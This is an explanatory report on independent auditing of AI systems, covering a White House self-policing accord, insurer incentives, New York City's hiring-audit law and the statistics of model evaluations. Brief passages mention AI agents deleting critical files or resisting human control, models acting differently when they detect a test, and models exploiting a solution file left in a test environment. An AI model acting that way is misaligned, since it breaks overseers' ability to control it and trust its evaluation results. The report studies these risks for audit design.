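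Not every signer thinks the accord is enough. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", and Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the Illinois law that mandates audits. The companies already take, or had already promised, some of the steps in the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

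### What the accord leaves open

A developer can keep its promise by hiring almost anyone because, as Desai complained, the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. The accord also accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a firm that only tests a model and never examines how the company makes decisions could qualify.

The accord also sets no external criteria. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that planned to test for chemical risks once a year could pass by doing so. The December dates are in an odd order too, since each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. A good auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them would later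 be judging its own advice.

There is also no date by which an audit must end. A contract signed on 31 December would meet the deadline, even if the auditor took two years to report. The White House says the job is to "monitor model safety", which suggests continuous work, whereas the September text refers to "independent assessments". A company could reasonably argue for either interpretation.

The auditor will report its findings to the board committee. The accord names no other recipient, although the signers expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Reporting to the board is a useful safeguard because the managers who run the controls cannot shelve the findings. But customers will know only what the company chooses to tell them, and they cannot judge an audit just from knowing that it took place.

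Anthropic, one of the signers, picked the consultancy Accenture for third-party safety evaluations before the accord existed, as Chen (2026) reported on 19 September in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. It is unclear whether Anthropic will also count Accenture as its auditor under the accord, and no other signer seems to have named an auditor. Accenture sells many other services to large companies. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before the work begins, but the accord does not require this.

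### Insurers and customers as enforcers

If the government does not check auditors, someone who would lose money from a bad audit might check them instead. Insurers are the best candidates, because they pay when a risk turns out to be worse than they thought.

Suppose the hiring-software company adds an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, to message applicants and schedule their interviews. A serious failure would cost $2 million. An insurer that knows nothing about the agent estimates a 3% chance of one each year, so it expects to pay $60,000 a year. Experience shows that agents that pass a particular audit have only a 1% chance of such a failure each year, which lowers the expected payout to $20,000. The insurer can then offer a discount of up to $40,000 for passing, and the company gains if the audit costs less than the discount.

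If the auditor becomes lenient and passes everyone, certified agents will fail as often as uncertified ones. An insurer that keeps good records will then withdraw the discount, without any official having to examine the auditor, and the company will have no financial reason to buy that certificate.

Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing* and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, expects insurers to create demand for audits. Those that cover businesses against interruptions could require an audit of any AI model the business depends on, and insurers could also refuse to cover the leading developers without one. Investors may ask for audits too, partly because a developer that skipped them could face shareholder lawsuits after an accident. Kahn (2026) reports these predictions in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent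 safety audits*, and notes that the AI insurer AIUC has given money to AVERI. Brundage does not treat private pressure as a substitute for law, and mentions regulation and international agreements as other ways to make developers hire auditors.

Customers can enforce standards through their contracts. An employer that buys the hiring software may be liable if the software discriminates, so it has good reason to demand an audit in which the auditor sees the logs. It can also specify the auditor's qualifications without waiting for legislation. But customers need bargaining power to set these terms. A large bank has it over a small software supplier, but a small business that wants a frontier model will probably have to accept whatever audit the developer offers.

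AIUC certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and also insures them. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC and the accountants' institute AICPA call their joint service the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The service's quarterly retests suit frequently changing software better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier's yearly visits.

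AIUC has mixed incentives. As an insurer, it loses money if it certifies unreliable agents, but as a seller of certificates, it earns more by certifying more agents. If most customers bought the certificate without the insurance, the second incentive would probably be stronger. A buyer deciding how far to trust an AIUC-1 certificate could ask whether AIUC has also insured that agent, and for how much.

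A few companies have started to use the scheme. In November 2026 BlackLine, which sells software for company finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The same month, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1. Both announcements come from companies with something to sell. Figures on premiums or claims would be better evidence, because they could show whether certified agents fail less often, but none seem to have been published.

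Insurance also has gaps that more experience will not close. An insurer loses money only if somebody makes a claim. The 400 women whom the hiring company left out of its count do not know that anything went wrong, so they are unlikely to sue, and an insurer could treat the model as a good risk. An insurer also pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $100 million, a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $100 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for an audit that would distinguish between them. It also cannot learn the odds of such an event from past claims. Insurance will therefore probably do more to improve audits of agents that handle payments or customer service than audits of frontier models for catastrophic risk.

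### Lenient auditors and thin audits

A company that is free to choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. One firm might insist on seeing the hiring model's logs, while a cheaper firm accepts the company's own spreadsheet. The first would find a ratio of 0.79 and fail the model. The second would probably find 0.87, and the company could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had checked its software. Even an honest manager might prefer the second firm, because it costs less and finishes sooner. Economists who studied pollution auditors in India found that the auditors went easier on factories that chose and paid them.

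Desai describes a less obvious version, in which an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, does competent work within it and issues a favourable report. The report may be entirely accurate, but if the main risks lie outside its scope, customers can easily mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. They are then worse informed than if the company had admitted that there had been no audit.

Some critics reject the approach altogether. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable and thought the accord balanced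 regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

Supporters can reply that auditors have to practise before anyone can write a sound standard for them. ISO/IEC 42001 certification developed in this order, as did the guidelines for private auditors in aviation and medical software that Stein and colleagues studied.

But in those fields, accreditors or public bodies could see the earlier work and learn from it. Under the accord, six auditors may each learn a great deal about one company and report it to that company's board committee. Outsiders would learn little about which methods worked, and a future standards committee might have to start again. The reply therefore depends on what companies publish. If each signer disclosed its auditor's scope, methods and main findings, along with the evidence the auditor could not obtain, the first round of audits could supply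 the experience that a standard needs. Much of this information would reveal no trade secrets.

People who want to wait for standards to mature also need a way to tell when they have. The Chamber called AB 1405 premature in July 2025, and a year later trade associations were still calling the field "virtually non-existent". Without a test of maturity, opponents could say the same in 2030. One possible test is to have two auditors examine the same system and records separately, then compare their findings. If competent auditors regularly agree, they probably share a method that an examiner could test, though they might also share the same mistakes. If they disagree, the comparison would show which questions a standard has to settle first. The six companies could try this in 2027 without a new law, by paying a second auditor to examine some of the same controls.

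## Whether to audit the model, the application or the company

People who call for AI audits often have different things in mind. Some want to test a model before its release, some want to inspect an application, such as diagnostic software that a hospital has bought, and others want to examine a company, for example to learn why a developer overruled its own safety team. A company could pass any one of these audits and fail the others, so two auditors can compare their findings only if they examined the same thing.

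An auditor can choose among five main subjects. The first is the model, which is the trained system on its own. The second is the application, which is the product someone builds around the model by adding instructions, filters, data sources and a user interface. The third is how one organisation uses the application, and the fourth is how that use affects people. The fifth is the company that developed the model, including its security and how it makes decisions.

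Faveri and colleagues suggest choosing the audit subject with a clear link between the system's use and its risks. This is sensible, but a single harm often has causes in several places.

### A general model in a benefits office

Suppose a city pays a contractor to build an assistant for its housing-benefit office. The contractor uses a general-purpose model from a frontier developer. The assistant reads each application and its attachments, works out the household's income, and recommends approving the claim, refusing it or asking for more documents. A caseworker makes the decision. The office handles 10,000 applications in the first year, and five things go wrong.

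The model reads English payslips well, but on Vietnamese ones it often mistakes monthly pay for weekly pay, which makes an applicant's income look more than four times as high. An auditor could discover this by giving the model a few thousand payslips with known answers. Such tests are quick and repeatable. Many products may use the same model, so correcting it helps them all, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to begin "upstream", with developers. But the auditor must first think of testing payslips. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that works on civil rights and civil liberties, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is hard to predict how people will use a system in different settings. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in *Under the radar* (2024) that evaluations alone cannot determine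 whether general models, or the products that use them, are safe in real conditions.

The second fault is in the application. To save money, the contractor's software sends the model only the first 20 pages of each file, and applicants with long files often put their medical evidence at the end. No test of the model would reveal this, because the model correctly handles every page it receives. An auditor of the application would submit complete files and notice that the assistant ignores the later pages.

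The third is in how the office uses the assistant. Under the contract, a caseworker must review every recommendation. An auditor who spends a week in the office learns that managers allow four minutes per case, and that caseworkers accept nearly all the wrong recommendations in a set of test cases. The software does what the contractor promised, but there is hardly any human check on it. Another office with the same software and more time per case might pass. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom quotes an expert, Chowdhury, who says that selling the same product to under-18s instead of adults can "completely change the game", and that places and disabilities matter too.

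The fourth fault appears only in the effects on applicants. The assistant asks for more documents whenever it is unsure of someone's income, and it did so 2,000 times in the first year. Of these applicants, 1,400 replied and received a decision, while 600 never replied and the office closed their cases. The office's quality team rechecks the 9,400 decided cases and finds errors in 94 of them, or 1%. An outside auditor contacts a random 100 of the 600 and learns that 40 qualified for the benefit but could not get a letter from an employer in time. That suggests about 240 people missed out on benefits they qualified for, none of whom are counted in the office's error rate.

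The auditor still has to estimate how many of the 240 qualified applicants gave up because of the assistant. Suppose 200 applicants gave up at the same stage in the previous year, when caseworkers worked alone. If 40% of them also qualified, the office would have lost 80 qualified applicants without the assistant, so the assistant accounts for about 160 of the 240. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed between the two years.

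Finally, at busy times the developer sends some requests to a smaller, cheaper model that nobody has tested on payslips. A manager approved this change without telling the safety team or the customers. The auditors of the model and the application could easily miss the change if they tested in a quiet week. An auditor of the developer would find it in the company's records of changes and approvals, but would probably never learn that a benefits office was among the customers.

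| What goes wrong | Audit of the model | Audit of the application | Audit of its use | Audit of effects | Audit of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads Vietnamese payslips | Yes, if the tests include them | Yes, if the test files include them | Perhaps | Signs only | Perhaps, in internal test results |
| Ignores pages after the twentieth | No | Yes | Perhaps | Signs only | No |
| Caseworkers accept wrong advice | No | No | Yes | Signs only | No |
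| Eligible applicants give up | No | Probably not | As closed cases | Yes | No |
| Smaller model at busy times | No | Only in a test at a busy time | Only in a visit at a busy time | Signs only | Yes |

The audit of effects would find signs of all five faults, since each eventually causes somebody to lose a benefit or receive it late. But it would explain only one, and only after a year of harm. Audits of the model and the application can be done before the office opens the service, and they give an engineer something specific to fix.

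### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess a component correctly and still mislead people about the company's risks. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it.

An auditor may examine only the developer's best-behaved product. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public version. An internal agent may be poorly controlled even if the flagship is well controlled, and a model can do harm without being released.

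Settings also change after an audit. The developer may relax a filter, connect a new tool or alter the rules that send requests to different models, as in the benefits office.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help in another, or when software links it to a series of tools. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

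The last error concerns security. A developer might protect its public service carefully but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, poorly guarded. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Auditors also need to look beyond the products to see how a company makes decisions about safety. A developer wants to release models quickly, and managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a release early. The test results an outsider sees may then be accurate but incomplete. An auditor needs to interview the team and read the records of the decision to find out whether this happened.

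Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors study a company's models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware together. The hardware is relevant because records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large training run or an internal system that it has not announced.

They also want audits to cover at least four areas of risk. In each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For a large developer, that might involve the following work.

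| Risk area | Examples | What an auditor might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, sexual images of children | Tests of dangerous capabilities, filters on the live service, records of past misuse |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent that deletes critical files, pursues the wrong goal or resists human control | Tests under realistic conditions, the permissions of internal agents, release decisions |
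| Information security | Theft of weights or customer data, sabotage of a model | Storage of weights, access to training systems, physical security of the hardware |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that AI causes or enables, encouragement of self-harm | Long test conversations, incident reports, decisions about features such as memory |

Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found that the four areas covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as false citations in a textbook. This shows that the areas are broad enough for reported incidents, but it can't show much about unreported harm. The case of the 240 people who lost their housing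 benefit, for example, would probably never have entered the database.

The list deliberately leaves out some slower changes, such as people losing skills as they rely on AI, or an economy becoming unable to function without it. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose auditing such risks, but they focus on harm traceable to something a company did or failed to do.

Nobody has a settled method for combining a model test, a security review and thirty interviews into one judgement about a company. Brundage and colleagues call for research into an organisational "safety case", a structured argument with evidence for each step. At the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, an auditor would spend a few weeks on a single system and could conclude little about the company as a whole. Readers have reason to be wary of anyone who presents such an audit as a judgement of the whole company.

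### The harms that most people meet

CDT fears that an audit system designed around disasters will neglect more common harms. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 alongside its review of current proposals, CDT describes eight factors that outside assessment needs in order to work. CDT also warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

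The proposals already show some evidence of the second danger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT found that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Brundage and colleagues similarly compared existing rules and found that California's and New York's laws on frontier models fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but leave out emergent social phenomena. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fully covers the first three areas and partly covers emergent social phenomena.

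Critics of model testing also argue that harm depends on the setting. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even a well-designed and well-run model evaluation cannot by itself prevent harm where people use the model. It proposes assessing the technology together with the organisation around it, and adds that people outside the companies that develop models often have the necessary expertise. In the benefits office, a welfare adviser could probably have predicted that applicants would struggle to get employers' letters, which an excellent machine-learning engineer might not have thought of.

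An audit of effects has to start with fairly open questions, because nobody can measure a harm before noticing it. Bogen (2025), who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, describes assessments ranging from open exploration of possible harms to measurement with a fixed metric. Interviews with applicants would be near the open end. Once the auditor had learned of the closed cases from them, next year's auditor could count the eligible people who gave up, and the city could set a limit on that number.

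The choice of question matters even when everyone agrees on the general problem. *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* (Nonnecke, 2024) points out that an auditor's definition of a risk determines which risks escape investigation. NIST has identified more than 50 types of bias, and reducing one may create another. For example, if the contractor made the assistant ask fewer questions, fewer applicants would give up, but the office might wrongly refuse more people with irregular earnings. An auditor should name the types of bias the audit covers and check how correcting one affects the others.

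Researchers have made some early attempts to make this work more systematic. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, and a rubric that rates both the process and its results. The researchers tried the framework on a resource-allocation tool in a public agency, a fairly close parallel to the benefits office. Such a trial can show that auditors can use the method, but someone would have to track what happened to applicants afterwards to learn whether it protects them.

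The best reply to CDT is that an audit of effects comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. For risks such as biological weapons, the auditor has to examine the model, its safeguards and the developer's security before anything happens. An audit of effects works better in a benefits office, where the damage is spread over many people, mostly reversible, and almost invisible from the developer's headquarters. An auditor can interview applicants after a year of wrong decisions, and the city can still repay them.

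The two sides therefore disagree more about which audits should come first than about method. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier audits need to be combined with assessments of particular sectors and deployments, and CDT does not claim that catastrophic risks are unimportant. But auditors are scarce, and legislators who have just passed a frontier audit law may feel that they have dealt with AI. CDT also worries that audited companies will gain influence over the system, known as capture, and that rules will keep out smaller competitors, creating "regulatory moats". Company-wide audits could well create such a moat if lawmakers required them of small firms, because a start-up can't spare a team to answer the auditor's questions as a developer with thousands of employees can.

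Whether an audit covers the model, the application or the company, someone has to be able to act on its findings. Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta before joining CDT, told The Deep View that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". At the benefits office, the choice of what to audit matters because only the developer can correct the model, only the contractor can send it the missing pages, and only the city can give caseworkers more time. An audit report that goes to one of them may leave the others' faults uncorrected.

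### The choice in existing laws

American policy on AI audits mostly focuses on the company. The Illinois mandate, California's registry law and the White House accord all concern audits of a company's internal controls, though in California the company may be a bank or an employer that only uses AI.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires audits of the application. CDT cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Auditing something close to the people affected is evidently not enough if the law defines it too narrowly.

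The EU's AI Act requires assessment of the model in some cases and the application in others, depending on the risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. For high-risk systems, such as software that helps a public authority decide who receives benefits, the assessment covers the application and its intended purpose. Once these rules apply, the contractor would have to assess its own product, and the benefits office would have to assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, but neither would need an outside auditor.

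The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring an independent audit of effects. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, children and public debate, and to pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they have met their duties. The Act would not apply to the benefits office. An outside auditor might examine the developer or test the model under these laws, but none of them would require anyone to contact the 600 applicants who never replied.

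### Different skills for different subjects

Testing a model for payslip errors requires knowledge of statistics and machine learning. Testing it for help with chemical weapons also requires a chemist. Auditors of the application need to know how to test software, and those who visit the office need to understand benefits law and notice when staff stop checking. Following up the 600 applicants requires a survey researcher and probably a Vietnamese interpreter. An auditor of the developer has to read decision records, assess security and recognise evasive answers in interviews.

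Hardly anyone can do all of this. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to take responsibility for the result and to hire subcontractors for specialised work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations, asks frontier developers to let several outside organisations work inside their companies, each with deep expertise in a particular risk. The signatories want these evaluators to examine the companies' practices and significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the systems, and to be free to report where they disagree. That freedom would be useful when, for example, a security specialist and a psychologist reach different conclusions about the same product.

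This is a problem for any plan to issue one general licence for AI auditors. An examination that covered all five subjects would probably be either too shallow to identify a specialist or so difficult that few people passed. If it covered only one subject, people would be licensed for work they had not been tested on. A registry does not solve this, since in California a firm that reviews company policies and a firm that tests models could receive the same kind of registration number.

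If every subject and sector had a separate licence, a small firm might need five to audit the benefits assistant properly, and a city might not find any firm that had them all. A reasonable compromise is to examine every auditor in evidence, independence and reporting, and then offer endorsements for particular subjects. The lead auditor would need the common qualification, and each specialist would need the endorsement for their part of the work. ISO/IEC 42006 is already a small step towards this because it requires audit teams to understand the client's sector, but it applies only to audits of management systems.

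Endorsements would also help the people who hire auditors. A city official hiring an auditor for the benefits assistant could check whether a firm had qualified to study effects on applicants, instead of finding out from its report that it had only reviewed the contractor's policies.

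## What an audit should measure against

A firm that can study how a benefits assistant affects applicants still needs to know what would count as a bad result. In the housing-benefit case, about 240 eligible people missed out on payments in one year. Somebody has to decide how many such losses the city will tolerate, and an auditor who sets the limit after seeing the results will struggle to defend it.

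*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defines audit criteria as conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, and that are clear enough for the auditor to determine from the evidence whether the system meets them. It cites the accountants' international standard, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and adds that the public should be able to read them. The White House's tests of frontier models did not meet that last condition, because they were still unpublished in September 2026.

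An auditor can compare a measurement with a numerical threshold, check whether a company followed a required process, hold the company to its own published commitments, or judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most audits combine these approaches, but a company can evade each one in a different way.

### Four kinds of criteria

The 80% rule in the hiring case is a numerical threshold, so anyone with the records can repeat the calculation, and the company cannot dispute the arithmetic. But the company can influence the result by choosing which months, jobs and applicants to count. It could also raise its interview rate for women to 80% of the rate for men without treating women more fairly, for example by interviewing them for jobs it has already filled.

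A process rule might instead require the company to test every version of its model for bias before release and have someone outside the product team approve the results. The auditor compares the list of releases with the test records and the approvals. Such rules are useful when nobody knows how to measure the outcome. ISO/IEC 42001 consists largely of them. A company can satisfy them with an easy test and an approver who signs everything. If the records show forty tests and no failures, the auditor has to check whether the test is too easy to find bias.

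Illinois will have auditors check developers against their own published commitments. These can be more detailed than a statute because the developer knows its own technology, and the developer has little basis for objecting that its own commitments are impractical. But developers can make an audit hard to fail by writing vague commitments. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the same 500 hacking tasks on every model before release, but can rarely show that it broke a promise to run "appropriate evaluations." Developers also revise their commitments, so the auditor has to establish which version applied on the day of each release. A developer that promises a lot also runs a greater risk of a bad report than a rival that promises little, which gives developers a reason to promise little unless the law sets a minimum.

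Judgement can catch problems that nobody foresaw when a rule was written. An auditor who was free to judge the hiring model as a whole could object that it rejects most disabled applicants, although the 80% rule covers only sex. The company would also find this harder to game, since it could not know in advance exactly what would satisfy the auditor. But it could look for an auditor who is relaxed about risk, and outsiders will have trouble telling a relaxed auditor from a well-informed one unless the report gives the estimated risk, the evidence for it and the reasons for accepting it. An auditor's training also gives her no special authority over the non-technical parts of the question. For example, a city's elected officials should decide how many wrong refusals to accept in return for faster decisions.

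### The impact ratio in New York City

The best-documented criteria for AI audits come from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* on automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer may not use such a tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.

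The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The ratio for women is 47.0 divided by 48.0, or 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

Some of these combinations are very small. The city's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects seven, or 41.2%. White men have the highest selection rate, at 52.2%, so the women's ratio is 0.79. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. At the usual 95% confidence level, seven out of 17 is compatible with an underlying selection rate from about 22% to 64%, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.4 or higher than 1.

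The rules therefore let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives a reason, the group's size and its selection rate. This avoids flagging a tool because of one person's application, but audits may never report a ratio for the smallest groups, even if a tool treats them very badly.

Pooling data from several employers produces larger numbers, and the rules allow it. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. But a large employer's results can hide a small one's, as in this invented case:

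| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 882 of 1,800 (49%) | 0.98 |
| Pooled data | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 942 of 2,000 (47.1%) | 0.94 |

Employer A can publish the pooled ratio of 0.94, although its own is 0.60. Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer has. Suppose a bank selects 20% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and a supermarket selects 60% of each. If 80% of the men apply to the supermarket and 80% of the women apply to the bank, with the rest applying to the other employer, the pooled ratio for women is 0.54. An auditor with enough data should calculate the ratio for each employer as well as for the pool.

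Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the published audit would show no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

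The outcome can also depend on who counts as a candidate. The rules count only people who have submitted "the necessary information or items in the format required by the employer". Under this definition, the hiring company might have been allowed to leave out the 400 women with supposedly incomplete applications, even though its model had rejected them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as particular months, if they disclose this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the difficulties they had while building software for these audits.

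The law also sets no pass mark. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, so this law lets an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate but not proof of discrimination. An employer that posted the hiring model's 0.79 would be complying with Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use the figure as evidence in a lawsuit.

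### How employers and the city responded

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits that the law was supposed to produce. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for information from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

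The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs no audit if it has no such tool, or if the tool's output does not weigh heavily enough in its decisions, and employers judge this for themselves. Of the 26 that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Their sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. They also searched only about four months after enforcement began.

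Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld unfavorable results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the search began. A lawyer might well advise withholding such a report, since the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a discrimination case could cost far more. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, however, so the fines could add up if the city pursued them. The reports also omitted about 20% of impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

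New York City pursued few cases under its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the gap is still wide given that the audits mostly just have to contain certain figures. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and written procedures.

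### When a model evaluation can serve as evidence

General-purpose models have no agreed equivalent of the impact ratio. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, and reports that its newest model cannot. The auditor has to decide whether the developer's tests justify that conclusion.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives outside evaluators advice from government bodies of nine countries and the European Union. It covers automatically graded tests, but much of it applies to other tests too. Five of its requirements matter particularly to an auditor.

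The test has to measure what the claim is about. A multiple-choice exam on computer security measures knowledge, but a claim about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks calls for tasks in which the model attacks a practice system. The International Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to justify their choice of tasks. A model may score too high because it saw the questions in training or found a solution file left in the test environment. It may score too low because it refused the task or misunderstood the instructions. Evaluators need to read transcripts to find these problems, since a refusal and a failed attempt can produce the same score.

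An audit also needs enough trials, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 2% of attempts, a single attempt will miss the ability 98% of the time. A hundred attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An attacker can usually try again, so for misuse the chance of success within a hundred attempts is more informative than the average. For the benefits assistant, the average matters more, since each applicant normally gets one reading.

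An audit should state a margin of uncertainty for each result. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of the subject, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%, so an auditor could not confidently say whether the model meets a 75% threshold. In a NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, which buyers and regulators usually care about more. Using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, the researchers show that explicit statistical models can often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

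The evaluator must try hard to draw out what the model can do, which specialists call "elicitation". A model may fail at a task it can do because of a clumsy prompt, too little time to reason or a missing tool. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt to raise the score on the final questions will overstate the model's ability. The International Network therefore recommends tuning on separate questions. With 500 questions, an evaluator might explore with five, tune on 370 and keep 125 unseen for the final run. A developer that hopes to find no dangerous capability has little reason to try hard at elicitation, so the auditor should ask for a record of the settings it tried and discarded. The auditor also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during testing, since they would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

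Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the evaluation. That requires the full logs, the exact model version, the test code, the settings and the name of the company that ran the model. The company matters because providers sometimes run the same model in compressed form or limit how much text it can read. A second evaluator who gets a different score needs these records to find out why.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during testing is only limited evidence of good behaviour in use.

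### What a perfect score establishes

If a developer reports that its model passed every safety test, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of roughly 3/*n*.

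A hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Three hundred rule out rates above about 1%, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times daily. An evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The formula also does not account for an attacker who searches for a request that works. If a legislature set a threshold of one catastrophic failure in a billion uses, nobody could check by testing whether a system met it. For rare and very serious failures, an auditor should therefore examine the safeguards and the developer's security as well as the test results.

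### What NIST and European bodies have published

NIST and its centre for testing advanced AI, CAISI, have published a lot of guidance since 2025, nearly all of it voluntary and much of it in draft. The draft that is probably most useful to auditors, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network built on this draft and was still linking to it in July 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST research findings on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because an agent that completes 80% of its tasks on every run may not complete the same 80% each time.

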